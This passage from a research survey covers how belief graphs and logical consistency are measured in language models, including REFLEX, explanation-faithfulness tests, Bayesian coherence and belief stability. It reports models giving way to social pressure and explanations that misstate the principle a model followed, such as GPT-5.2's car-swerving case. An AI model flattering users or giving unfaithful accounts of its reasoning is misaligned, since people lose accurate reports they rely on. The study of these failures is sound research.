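In maieutic prompting, the model supplies the connecting statements too. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement was true and also why it was false, then questioned it about each explanation in the same way. They kept a chain of explanations only if it ended in a statement that GPT-3 accepted while rejecting its negation, or the reverse. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, accuracy rose from 60.3% with ordinary prompting to 85.2%. However, an explanation doesn't show that GPT-3 accepts a rule linking it to the original statement. GPT-3 might offer "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek" as a reason to deny that he is in Star Wars,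 but the researchers didn't ask it whether being in one rules out being in the other. In the main experiments, a classifier again decided how the statements were related.

Kassner and colleagues, who built BeliefBank, had suggested asking the model for the rules as well as its beliefs. In 2023, they and two other researchers did this with a system called REFLEX.

### How REFLEX builds a graph

The graphs in *Language Models with Rationality* have two kinds of nodes. A statement node holds a sentence, the model's judgment of whether it is true, and the model's confidence in that judgment. A rule node holds a rule of the form "if these premises are all true, then so is this conclusion" and the model's confidence in that rule. Lines connect each rule node to its premises and its conclusion. This design can represent a belief that follows only from several others together, unlike a graph whose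 edges each connect just two beliefs.

For the question "Which animal gives live birth?", with the options "giraffe" and "spider", REFLEX works as follows:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "Giraffes give live birth".
2. It asks the model whether the statement is true and records the verdict and confidence.
3. It asks for premises that would together imply the statement. The model offers "Mammals give live birth" and "A giraffe is a mammal".
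4. It asks whether these premises do imply the statement, and adds the rule with the model's confidence in it.
5. It treats each premise as a new statement and returns to step 2, down to a depth of five.

REFLEX also writes a negation of each statement, such as "Giraffes do not give live birth", and looks for premises that would support the negation. Another rule is that exactly one of the pair should be true, though the solver can break it and incur a penalty. At least one answer option must be true, and accepting more than one also incurs a penalty.

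A single question produces a graph with hundreds of nodes. Each request to the model takes about two seconds, so building the graph takes about ten seconds if many requests run at once and several minutes if they run one by one. The solver then runs in less than a millisecond.

The researchers used Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to generate premises and judge rules. Entailer accepted both answers to the question about live birth and was more confident about the spider. One premise it generated for that answer was "A spider is a rodent".

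### The search for the cheapest repair

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" with confidence 0.9 and "All vertebrates have brains" with confidence 0.8. It holds the rule that these two imply "A viper has a brain" with confidence 0.7, yet it rejects that conclusion with confidence 0.3. Here, confidence belongs to the verdict, so 0.3 means a weak rejection and not a 30% probability of "True". Overriding a verdict or breaking a rule costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and

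weight = exp(−total cost)

| Repair | Total cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "A viper has a brain" | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Keep all three verdicts and break the rule | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Reject "All vertebrates have brains" | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Reject "A viper is a vertebrate" | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The repair with the lowest penalty is to accept that a viper has a brain. *Language Models with Rationality* describes the best set of labels as the one with the minimum weight, but by its own definition the set with the lowest penalty has the maximum weight. The solver minimises the penalty, so the error is only in the wording.

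Three statements can be labelled true or false in eight combinations, and dividing each combination's weight by the sum of all eight weights gives its probability. The repair with the lowest penalty is the most probable combination, at only 24%. A viper has a brain in four of the combinations, whose probabilities add up to 49.6%. The repaired graph would mark this conclusion as true because it is true in the most probable combination, even though it is slightly more likely to be false.

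The actual system rescales the confidences before the search, because Entailer's raw values cluster near 0 and 1. With the published settings, a verdict with a raw confidence of 0.87 counts as about 0.31. The rescaling lowers the confidences of rules even more. A rule that Entailer holds at 0.99 counts as about 0.71, but one held at 0.90 counts as less than 0.03, so the solver can break it with almost no penalty. A stated rule therefore has little effect on the result unless the model is nearly certain of it.

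Sometimes breaking a rule is the cheapest repair. REFLEX then deletes the rule, so what remains of the graph has no contradictions by construction.

### What the repairs achieved

The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice science and common-sense questions. They took the rules whose premises the model accepts and defined consistency as the share whose conclusion it also accepts.

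| Question set | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

On its own, Entailer broke about one in eight of the rules whose premises it accepted, even though it had generated those premises itself. For example, it believed that heating ice melts it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two claims imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion.

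The improvement in consistency is less informative because the researchers measured it by counting broken rules, which is what the solver is designed to minimize. A fairer test would hide some of the rules from the solver and check whether the repaired beliefs satisfy them anyway. Accuracy, which is an independent check, barely changed. The repaired answers were right on about two more questions on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz, so there is little sign that they are closer to the truth.

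Most of REFLEX's improvement in consistency seems to come from cases where the model gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation, or accepted two competing options. Such contradictions reveal little about how one belief supports another. On a separate set of development questions, consistency was 87.5% for the model alone and 96.1% with REFLEX. It still reached 93.8% when the solver couldn't use the rules that run from premises to conclusions, but only 90.4% when it couldn't use the negation pairs.

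The negation pairs are still essential to the measure. A model that labeled every statement "True" would satisfy every rule from premises to conclusions, and its inconsistency would show only because it also accepted negations such as "A viper has no brain".

To find out why REFLEX fails, the researchers read 50 EntailmentBank questions it had answered wrongly. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a necessary rule. For example, REFLEX answered that a human cannot survive losing a lung, rather than the liver, because no rule included the fact that people have two lungs. In another 30%, the model was confident of something false, such as that river deltas are reservoirs. About 10% involved bad rules, often because of words like "some". The model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour from "Some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "Breathing is a kind of movement".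 Ambiguous statements accounted for about 10%, and questions with more than one defensible answer for about another 10%. In one, the model judged it false that mountain glaciers could always provide fresh water, since glaciers will not always exist.

The bad rules show the difference between an avowed rule and an entailment. Someone trying to improve the answers would remove the rule about breathing as an error, but it belongs in a graph of the model's beliefs.

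### Logical consistency in newer models

Discussing such graphs in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, REFLEX researcher Peter Clark said the models' world views were "only partially coherent". Those models are now old, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a full REFLEX graph for a current model, although any chat model can answer the questions needed to build one.

The most similar work is *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024), which used GPT-3.5. It generates statements that support or contradict a claim, then uses the model's confidence in them to revise the claim's probability. This keeps probabilities, which a search for the single best combination discards.

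More recent studies test consistency without building a graph around each question. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 gave equivalent answers to logically equivalent versions of a question. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model was consistent on 86% of items in propositional logic and 84% of those about conditional fallacies, but on only 50% of those with stacked negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Reasoning step by step helped with the negations but introduced new errors with words such as "all" and "some". Negations in a belief graph for a current model therefore need careful wording, because a program that puts "It is not true that" in front of every statement will sometimes produce a double negative, and the graph may then record a contradiction that comes from the wording.

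Consistency scores also need a baseline. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, point out that some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. "If A, then B" fails in only one of the four combinations of truth values, so random answers satisfy it 75% of the time. They correct for this with

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which turns a score of 0.95 on such a rule into 0.80, and a score of 0.80 into 0.20. REFLEX's measure has a lower baseline because it counts only rules whose premises the model accepts, but a coin toss on each conclusion would still score 50%.

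Richardson and colleagues applied their measure to models trained only to continue text. A model that continues "When driving, it is not safe to drink" with "alcohol" should rate that word as implausible when "not" is removed. The models did poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusion and agreement between paraphrases, and larger models satisfied some rules less often than smaller ones. Chat models have had further training, so these results may not apply to them.

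Contradictions can also involve more than two answers. "All vertebrates have brains", "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has no brain" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates a model's answers to moral questions into formal logic and compares them two at a time, which would miss a conflict of this kind. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead adds each new answer to a growing set of formal statements. When the set becomes contradictory, a solver picks out a group of answers that cannot all be true, so this method would catch the conflict. For a belief graph, that group is more useful than a consistency score because it shows which answers conflict.

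None of these tests changes the model. A system called LoCo-LMs instead trains a model to satisfy logical rules, according to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). If the training works, the model's answers should follow the rules without a solver.

### A dependency graph for debates

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) also uses avowed edges. It describes a system in which models debate to develop positions on questions without a settled answer, such as whether free will exists. Each debater is a copy of OpenAI's o4-mini with an assigned outlook, such as "Empiricist" or "Supernaturalist". It writes down a thesis and the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions behind it, and states which of these depend on which. The resulting Belief Dependency Graph cannot contain loops, unlike the graphs that editing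 produces.

The debater also gives each item a strength between 0 and 1. No item may be stronger than the weakest item that it depends on, so an assumption with strength 0.6 limits every claim that rests on it to 0.6. A formula then sets the strength of the thesis. With *n* claims and the default settings, it is

thesis strength = average claim strength × *n* / (*n* + 1)

The debaters challenge each other's items, and a judge, also o4-mini, decides each exchange. If the judge upholds a challenge, the defending debater has to weaken something in its graph. Before each revision, the system shows the debater which kinds of change would raise the strength of its thesis the most.

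Giovannelli and Kent say that these strengths can be read as Bayesian degrees of belief, but the rules don't fit that reading. If A entails B, a coherent reasoner must be at least as confident in B as in A, whereas the cap makes B at most as strong as A. For example, someone may be sure that a viper has a brain but less sure that it is a vertebrate, and the cap rules this out. The formula also makes a thesis stronger when more claims support it. One certain claim gives a thesis a strength of 0.5, while ten claims of strength 0.6 give it about 0.55. The numbers make more sense as a measure of how well a debater has defended its position.

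The final graphs also depended heavily on the judge. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates about free will for each way of judging. The Empiricist did better when the judge scored only logic, or logic and ethics equally. The Supernaturalist did better with similar arguments when the judge scored only ethics. A Belief Dependency Graph records a position that o4-mini developed for an assigned character under a particular judge, and the same model produced opposing graphs in a single debate.

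Other recent systems use graphs to keep track of a task. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) connects claims to partial answers and open questions, with edges that mean "supports", "requires" or "contradicts". *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims and inferences from what a model writes while it solves a puzzle. Neither kind of graph shows whether the model would stand by a claim if asked about it separately.

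### Whether avowed rules predict what the model does

The REFLEX paper calls its graphs faithful explanations of the whole system's answers, because the system computes each answer from the graph. The paper explicitly makes no claim about the model's internal reasoning. REFLEX never changes the model's weights, so without the solver Entailer would still deny that heating ice leaves a puddle.

A model may endorse a rule whenever asked, even if the rule has nothing to do with why it holds the conclusion. Similarly, a person who believes that vipers have brains because they dissected one may also agree that all vertebrates have brains, though they didn't use that rule to reach their belief. This concern applies particularly to Entailer, which had learned to supply premises on request.

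A better test is whether a model's stated beliefs predict its other answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. If a model's explanation for why dolphins swim is that all aquatic animals swim, it should also answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the stated rule was a poor guide to its behaviour, even though the answer about starfish is correct.

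Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgment. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

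gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

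Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. A belief graph built from its first explanation would therefore include a rule that the model did not follow in the second case.

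*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for models asked to explain their mistakes and unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five other models predict what the explaining model would do in altered versions of the conversation. Further training produced confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The reasons a model gives may therefore be more useful for routine judgments than for the odd behaviour that someone would most want a belief graph to explain.

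These studies test reasons for single decisions, not rules between factual beliefs. The evidence is stronger for the beliefs themselves, since Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief, inferred from a capable model's replies, helps to predict its replies to new prompts. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment on the rules, which is to collect pairs of statements for which a model accepts "if A, then B", along with similar pairs for which it rejects the rule, then change its answer on A and compare how often its answer on B changes. Hase and colleagues came close when they corrected the model's answer to the first statement in each LeapOfThought pair and its answers to the second improved, but people had written those rules and nobody asked the model whether it agreed with them.

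The rules a model states could also fail this experiment because of the editing method. In the artificial world of Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, edits rarely changed the beliefs that depended on the edited one. Supplying A in the prompt would be a fairer test of the rules.

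## Statistical studies: answers that vary together or shift with a premise

Researchers can look for connections between beliefs by collecting many answers to each question and checking which questions' answers vary together, or by putting a statement in the prompt and seeing which other answers shift. Neither method requires editing the model or asking it to endorse rules. Both need only the model's replies, so they work even when its weights are secret. But the connections they find depend heavily on what the researcher varies.

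### Where the variation comes from

Measuring a correlation requires answers that vary, but a trained model has fixed weights. Suppose a researcher asks about A and B 200 times each, using the same wording and a new conversation for every question. The answers may differ, because the program picks each token at random according to its probabilities. But nothing carries over between conversations, so accepting A in one doesn't affect accepting B in another, and the expected correlation is zero for every pair of statements. To get edges, the researcher has to vary something that can affect both answers.

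| What varies | What an edge between A and B means | Likely confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, with both questions in one conversation | The reply about one statement affected the reply about the other | The order of the questions |
| Wording | Rewordings that change the answer on A tend to change the answer on B | A leaning towards "True" under some wordings |
| Persona | Characters who accept A also tend to accept B when the model plays them | Stereotypes in the training text |
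| Training checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) | The model came to accept A and B at about the same time | General improvement |
| Different models | Models that accept A also tend to accept B | Size, developer and shared training text |

Checkpoints would probably give the least informative edges. A model learns thousands of unrelated facts during the same training, so almost any two true statements would be correlated.

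Comparing answers across different models is the method most like a survey of people, but it only works if the models disagree. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested 106 models with 150,000 queries each and found that the advanced ones share a "crystallized value core" that doesn't reflect human diversity. If nearly all strong models give the same answer, any correlation with that answer depends on a few exceptions. When those exceptions are weaker models, an edge between two beliefs may only reflect the difference between strong and weak models.

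Question order can determine whether an edge appears. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), researchers gave the models a personality test and the Political Compass Test, which has an economic and a social axis. When the personality test came first, GPT-3.5's agreeableness correlated at −0.35 with its economic score and −0.40 with its social score, so more agreeable answers went with more progressive ones. When the political test came first, the correlations were much weaker and none was statistically significant. The earlier answers probably acted as premises for the later ones.

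### What remains when other answers stay fixed

If one factor moves many answers, a network of ordinary correlations will join them all. A partial correlation measures what is left of the correlation between A and B when the researcher holds a third variable C fixed:

r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

In the earlier example of the schoolteacher and the medieval scholar, the two answers correlate at 0.375 (r_AB), and each correlates at 0.612 with the persona. Since 0.612 × 0.612 is also 0.375, the partial correlation is zero and the edge disappears.

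This works only if the researcher recorded the persona. If every node is a belief, the researcher can hold only other beliefs fixed, and these are imperfect indicators of the persona. Suppose a third statement behaves just like A and B, so that every pair correlates at 0.375. Holding the third answer fixed lowers the correlation between A and B to 0.27, and holding ten such answers fixed lowers it to 0.08. The edges get weaker but don't disappear, even though none of these beliefs depends on another.

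The graphical lasso is a common way to remove weak edges. It estimates all the partial correlations together and sets the small ones to exactly zero. *SimPol* (2026) applied it to survey answers from 23 European countries and also built networks of ordinary rank correlations. The paper notes that rank correlations show whether two beliefs vary together across people, while the graphical lasso shows whether they still do after controlling for all the other beliefs.

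Controlling for more beliefs isn't always safer. If A and B both affect C, holding C fixed creates a correlation between A and B, just as Harry's sneeze connected his cold with the cat.

### Values and attitudes

Many of these studies concern values, whose relationships psychologists have already mapped. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, human values form a circle, where each value is compatible with its neighbours and conflicts with those opposite. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) uses the circle to test whether a model's replies in one conversation resemble those of a single person.

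Models can reproduce the circle when a prompt gives them values to hold. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used such prompts to simulate populations answering a standard values questionnaire, then correlated the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, produced the expected circle, and every model's correlations were close to the human ones. Larger and generally stronger models were not consistently closer.

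Personas without assigned values show a similar but rougher pattern. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compared correlations between attitudes across personas with those across human annotators. Altruism and racist beliefs, for example, had a moderate negative correlation in people and in every model except the weakest, Gemma-2b. The other models' overall patterns of correlation were also closer to the human pattern than those of random scores were. However, the personas didn't cover the full range of attitudes, which usually makes correlations look weaker than they are.

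*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) treated the language models themselves as survey subjects. Subjects that scored high on risk-taking tended to score low on Schwartz's values of security (a correlation of −0.78) and conformity (−0.72), while social responsibility correlated positively with benevolence (0.65). These results are sensible, but they are weak evidence of how beliefs support each other. Enjoying risk and caring little about security are nearly the same attitude, so the two scales may just measure the same thing.

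### The model's picture of human beliefs

A persona network that resembles a human one may reflect what the model has learned about people without showing how its own beliefs are connected. For example, a model might predict that someone who believes in ghosts also believes in astrology, yet reject both. Its belief graph would then include "People who believe in ghosts tend to believe in astrology" as a single node, which would not justify an edge between ghosts and astrology.

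Some studies measure this knowledge of people directly. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one attitude statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another, but never asked for GPT-4o's own opinion. Covering every ordered pair of the 64 statements, with five possible answers to the first, took 64 × 63 × 5 = 20,160 prompts. The researchers then compared the predictions with the correlations in real people's answers.

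Small models can only roughly predict a person's beliefs from their other beliefs. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested how well nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted the votes of 5,775 users of a debating website. Without information about the user, the models had an average F1 score of 50.5 out of 100, close to guessing. Demographic details raised it to 56.0, the user's earlier opinions to 56.5, and both together to 57.8. The best model reached 63.5. Demographics alone helped most with politics and religion, while earlier opinions helped more with topics such as sport and entertainment.

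A model can also be used to measure people's beliefs rather than its own. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*, Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to infer social media users' belief networks from their posts, then checked the results against human annotators and survey data.

To study the model's own beliefs, a researcher would have to leave out the personas and vary something that doesn't give the model a character to play, such as the wording. Current models may then give almost the same answers every time, leaving little variation to correlate.

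### From correlations to arrows

Some algorithms propose causal arrows from correlations alone. The best known is the Peter-Clark or PC algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables.
2. Remove the edge between two variables if they are independent, or become independent when some of the other variables stay fixed.
3. Find cases where A and B have no edge between them but both have an edge to C. If holding C fixed was not what made A and B independent, draw A → C ← B.
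4. Add any further arrows that avoid loops and avoid creating new patterns of this kind. Leave the remaining edges without arrowheads.

The algorithm assumes that no outside factor affects two of the variables, that there are no loops, that effects don't cancel exactly, and that the samples are independent. Persona studies break the first assumption by design, since the persona is an outside factor that can affect every answer.

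Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, used this algorithm on two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B, and then tested the arrows. They measured 17 values, such as achievement, empathy and resilience, with more than 20 questions each. To vary the answers, they used 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, plus an empty role. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate features. They amplified the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt, one at a time, by a factor of 100. Combining every role with every feature gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 sets of scores.

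They tested with 25 new roles and a separate set of questions. Whenever a new role or an amplified feature changed one value, they checked whether the values downstream of it in the graph also changed. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory. The table gives the percentage of values that changed.

| | Learned graph, downstream values | Learned graph, other values | Reference graph, downstream values | Reference graph, other values |
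|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new role | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, amplified feature | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, new role | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, amplified feature | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graph predicted changes better than GPT-4o's graph did. In GPT-4o's graph, downstream values changed less often than the others. The gap between downstream and other values was large only for Llama with amplified features.

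These results are stronger evidence for the connections between values than for their directions. To confirm an arrow from achievement to resilience, a researcher would have to directly change only achievement. But assigning a new role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, and amplifying a feature changed about four in either model. Resilience could therefore have changed because the role affected it directly, rather than through achievement. Some values may also change easily whatever the cause, like the fragile answers in the editing experiments. Comparing the graph with a plain correlation network, or with a copy with its arrows reversed, would show whether the directions add any information.

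Kang and colleagues also had Gemma and Llama draw their own graphs of how the values affect each other, but these did no better than GPT-4o's. This is some evidence that the connections a model states can differ from the ones in its behaviour, although both models are small and old.

### What a shift after a premise can mean

Supplying a premise solves the problem of direction, because the researcher chooses whether to put A or not-A in the prompt before the model answers. If the model's answer about B differs between the two prompts, the change in the prompt caused the difference. It may still have done so for reasons that have little to do with a stored connection between A and B.

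A model's answer can shift with a premise that is only weakly related to it, as an example from *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows. When asked which queen co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, a model consistently gave the right answer, Queen Emma. Xu and colleagues then showed it another participant's correct answer that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom. The model now said that Queen Victoria had co-founded the hospital, apparently because another queen had been mentioned. A graph built by comparing the model's answers with and without the premise would gain an arrow from Victoria's reign to the founding of a Hawaiian hospital.

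The definition of premise dependence compares A with not-A, which removes much of this effect. "Queen Victoria did not reign over the United Kingdom" also mentions her, so it should bias the answer towards her about as much as the affirmative sentence does.

Even with this comparison, a model may simply be complying with the premise, either by treating it as a hint about which answer the user wants or by playing along for the sake of argument. It may also infer B from A on the spot, even if its usual answer on B doesn't depend on A. Sutradhar and Roger had to train their model on many facts before it reliably treated a premise as something it knew.

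Further questions can help separate these explanations. The researcher can keep the same prompt and ask whether A is true. If the model answers no but still changes its answer on B, it is probably reacting to the wording. The researcher can also attribute the premise to a less reliable source, such as a stranger's joke. If the effect doesn't shrink, the model is probably complying with the prompt.

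### Whether the shifts follow Bayes' rule

When a premise shifts a coherent reasoner's belief, the shift should match the reasoner's other probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a set of prompts. In one, a speaker who prefers "social observers" is about to name a favourite author.

In an example with invented numbers, a model first assigns equal probability to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare being the favourite author. It also rates an Austen fan as four times as likely as a Shakespeare fan to express this preference. After reading the preference, the model should give odds of 4 to 1 for Austen, so the expected update in log odds is log 4 = 1.39. If it gives odds of 2 to 1, the observed update is log 2 = 0.69.

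In general, for two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities over many cases. Imran and colleagues used 6,460 cases in ten categories and obtained each probability in a separate run of the model. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters. In the models they tabulated, the update went in the expected direction in 64 to 76% of cases. Larger models scored higher with few exceptions.

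All the models seemed to update too little. In the tabulated models, the observed update rose by only 0.30 to 0.48 units for each unit of expected update. The shortfall may be partly an artefact, because random error in the expected updates flattens the fitted line even for a model that updates perfectly. Such error can come, for example, from the exact wording of the evidence.

The coefficient ignores such shortfalls, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier researchers, who measured the size of errors, found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A program that only tracked which phrases occur together could also score well without much reasoning, because any consistent set of word frequencies obeys Bayes' rule. The tests cover models trained only to continue text. The case of the favourite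 author concerns a speaker's tastes, so the shift is in how the model represents people.

Researchers have since extended the measure to beliefs that a model states in words and beliefs read from its internal numbers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) takes the expected updates in a game from the probabilities that the opponent model assigns to its own moves, and stresses that the coefficient measures self-consistency.

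### Whether separate probabilities fit together

Some current models give probabilities that fit together closely. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

where the sum runs over every possible state z of some unknown factor. The ideal reasoner in the artificial world used the same law to average over schools. Here the unknown factor might be whether a source that has reported a claim is careful, which the model has to judge from the source's track record. A coherent model's direct answer about the claim should equal the sum calculated from its other answers. In belief-graph terms, the law checks the confidence at one node against the confidence at another and the strength of the arrow between them.

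Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. On the log-odds scale, those gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All the models did well on artificial items that stated every number and needed only a calculation. On claims with several linked parts, Haiku's direct answers exceeded the calculated ones by an average of 0.22 even when the item stated every number. The gaps were largest when such claims had only verbal evidence, such as "usually", averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

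Asking some questions in three wordings showed that gaps of the same size can have different causes. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps remained after averaging, which means its probabilities were inconsistent and not just sensitive to wording. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors relative to the true probability. This is partly automatic, because when two estimates of the same number are far apart, at least one must be wrong.

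Wording affects measurements of premise dependence. The gap typically varied between wordings by 0.16 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Haiku, or about 4 and 16 percentage points near 50%. An edge's weight is also a difference between answers, so a weight of 0.10 from a single wording could easily be noise. The edges in this test come from fictional records in the prompt, so good scores don't show that a model's stored beliefs are equally coherent.

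*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks models for the probabilities of related future events, both in a single conversation and in separate ones. Coherence is easier in a single conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and only has to keep new ones consistent with them. Separate conversations are better for a belief graph because they test whether one consistent set of probabilities lies behind all the answers.

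### Whether well-supported beliefs resist pressure

If connections between beliefs matter, a belief that fits well with the rest should be harder to dislodge. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a score. For a belief P,

stability of P = share of the other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which P given x stays above the belief threshold

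If a graph has an arrow to P from every statement that would push P's probability below the threshold, the stability of P is the share of possible arrows that are missing. Dies and colleagues got these probabilities from a probe rather than by asking the models. The probe is a small program that uses a model's internal numbers to detect whether the model treats a sentence as true, false or neither. They applied it to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

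Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Confidence in a belief predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, less stable beliefs changed more than equally confident but more stable ones when a user repeatedly challenged them.

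The differences between topics are harder to interpret. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. If a model gives x a 30% chance of being false, "Given x, P" can be at most 70% likely to be true, even if x has nothing to do with P. Medical beliefs may score lower partly because the models are less sure of medical statements in general. Comparing beliefs within one topic is fairer because they are tested against almost the same list of statements.

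Xu and colleagues measured support by asking about neighbouring facts. They started with 2,000 questions about facts that don't change over time and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write three kinds of question around each answer:

- Yes-or-no questions about an attribute of the answer, such as where a city is.
- Yes-or-no questions about something that must be true if the answer is right.
- Multiple-choice questions that require telling the answer apart from similar ones.

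Another copy of the model then tried to answer each question without seeing the expected answer, and a second model checked the facts on the web. At least two of three human experts also had to approve each question. These checks left about eight neighbouring questions per fact.

The score multiplies the share of correct replies to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its *m* neighbours:

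score = p(main) × (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m)^(1/m)

If a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbours right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.71. A single neighbour that it never gets right makes the score zero.

When asked where in Waldo County, Maine, a railway began, one model correctly answered Belfast, but when asked separately, it denied that Belfast is in Waldo County. After a prompt told it that "verified records" place Burnham Junction in the county, the model changed its answer to the railway question to Burnham Junction.

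Xu and colleagues tested resistance on facts that a model had answered correctly in essentially every sample, by showing it wrong answers from other supposed participants or misleading text from sources of varying authority. In a pilot with 995 such facts, unanimous wrong answers cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 100% to 33.8%. In the main tests of four models, wrong answers from the supposed participants lowered accuracy by 23 to 29% for the 35% of facts with the lowest scores, and by 11 to 19% for the 35% with the highest. Asking a model to reconsider its reply usually helped, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse.

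Consistent neighbours therefore predict resistance, but they may not cause it. Facts with high scores were also easier and better known, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for facts with low scores. A model has presumably read more about a famous person, so it will know more neighbouring facts and also hold the main one more firmly, even if neither supports the other. Comparing facts of equal popularity would help rule this out. The score also doesn't measure whether one answer affects another, because people and other models chose the neighbouring facts, and Xu and colleagues measured only whether the model knew them.

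Xu and colleagues also tried to make new beliefs more robust. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known, then trained it to give the same answers after related or irrelevant text. Under pressure, it was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The new method used three times as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain. Because it trains a model to ignore what precedes a question, it could also make the model less likely to change its answer even when a premise justifies the change. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to protect false beliefs from correction.

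## Measurements inside the model: gradients and representations

The connections described so far all come from a model's replies. A researcher who has the weights can also look inside the model to investigate why two answers change together. Gradients measure how each answer would change if the weights changed slightly. Representations are the lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes a statement, and a simple classifier can often use them to predict whether the statement is true.

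### Why changing one answer moves another

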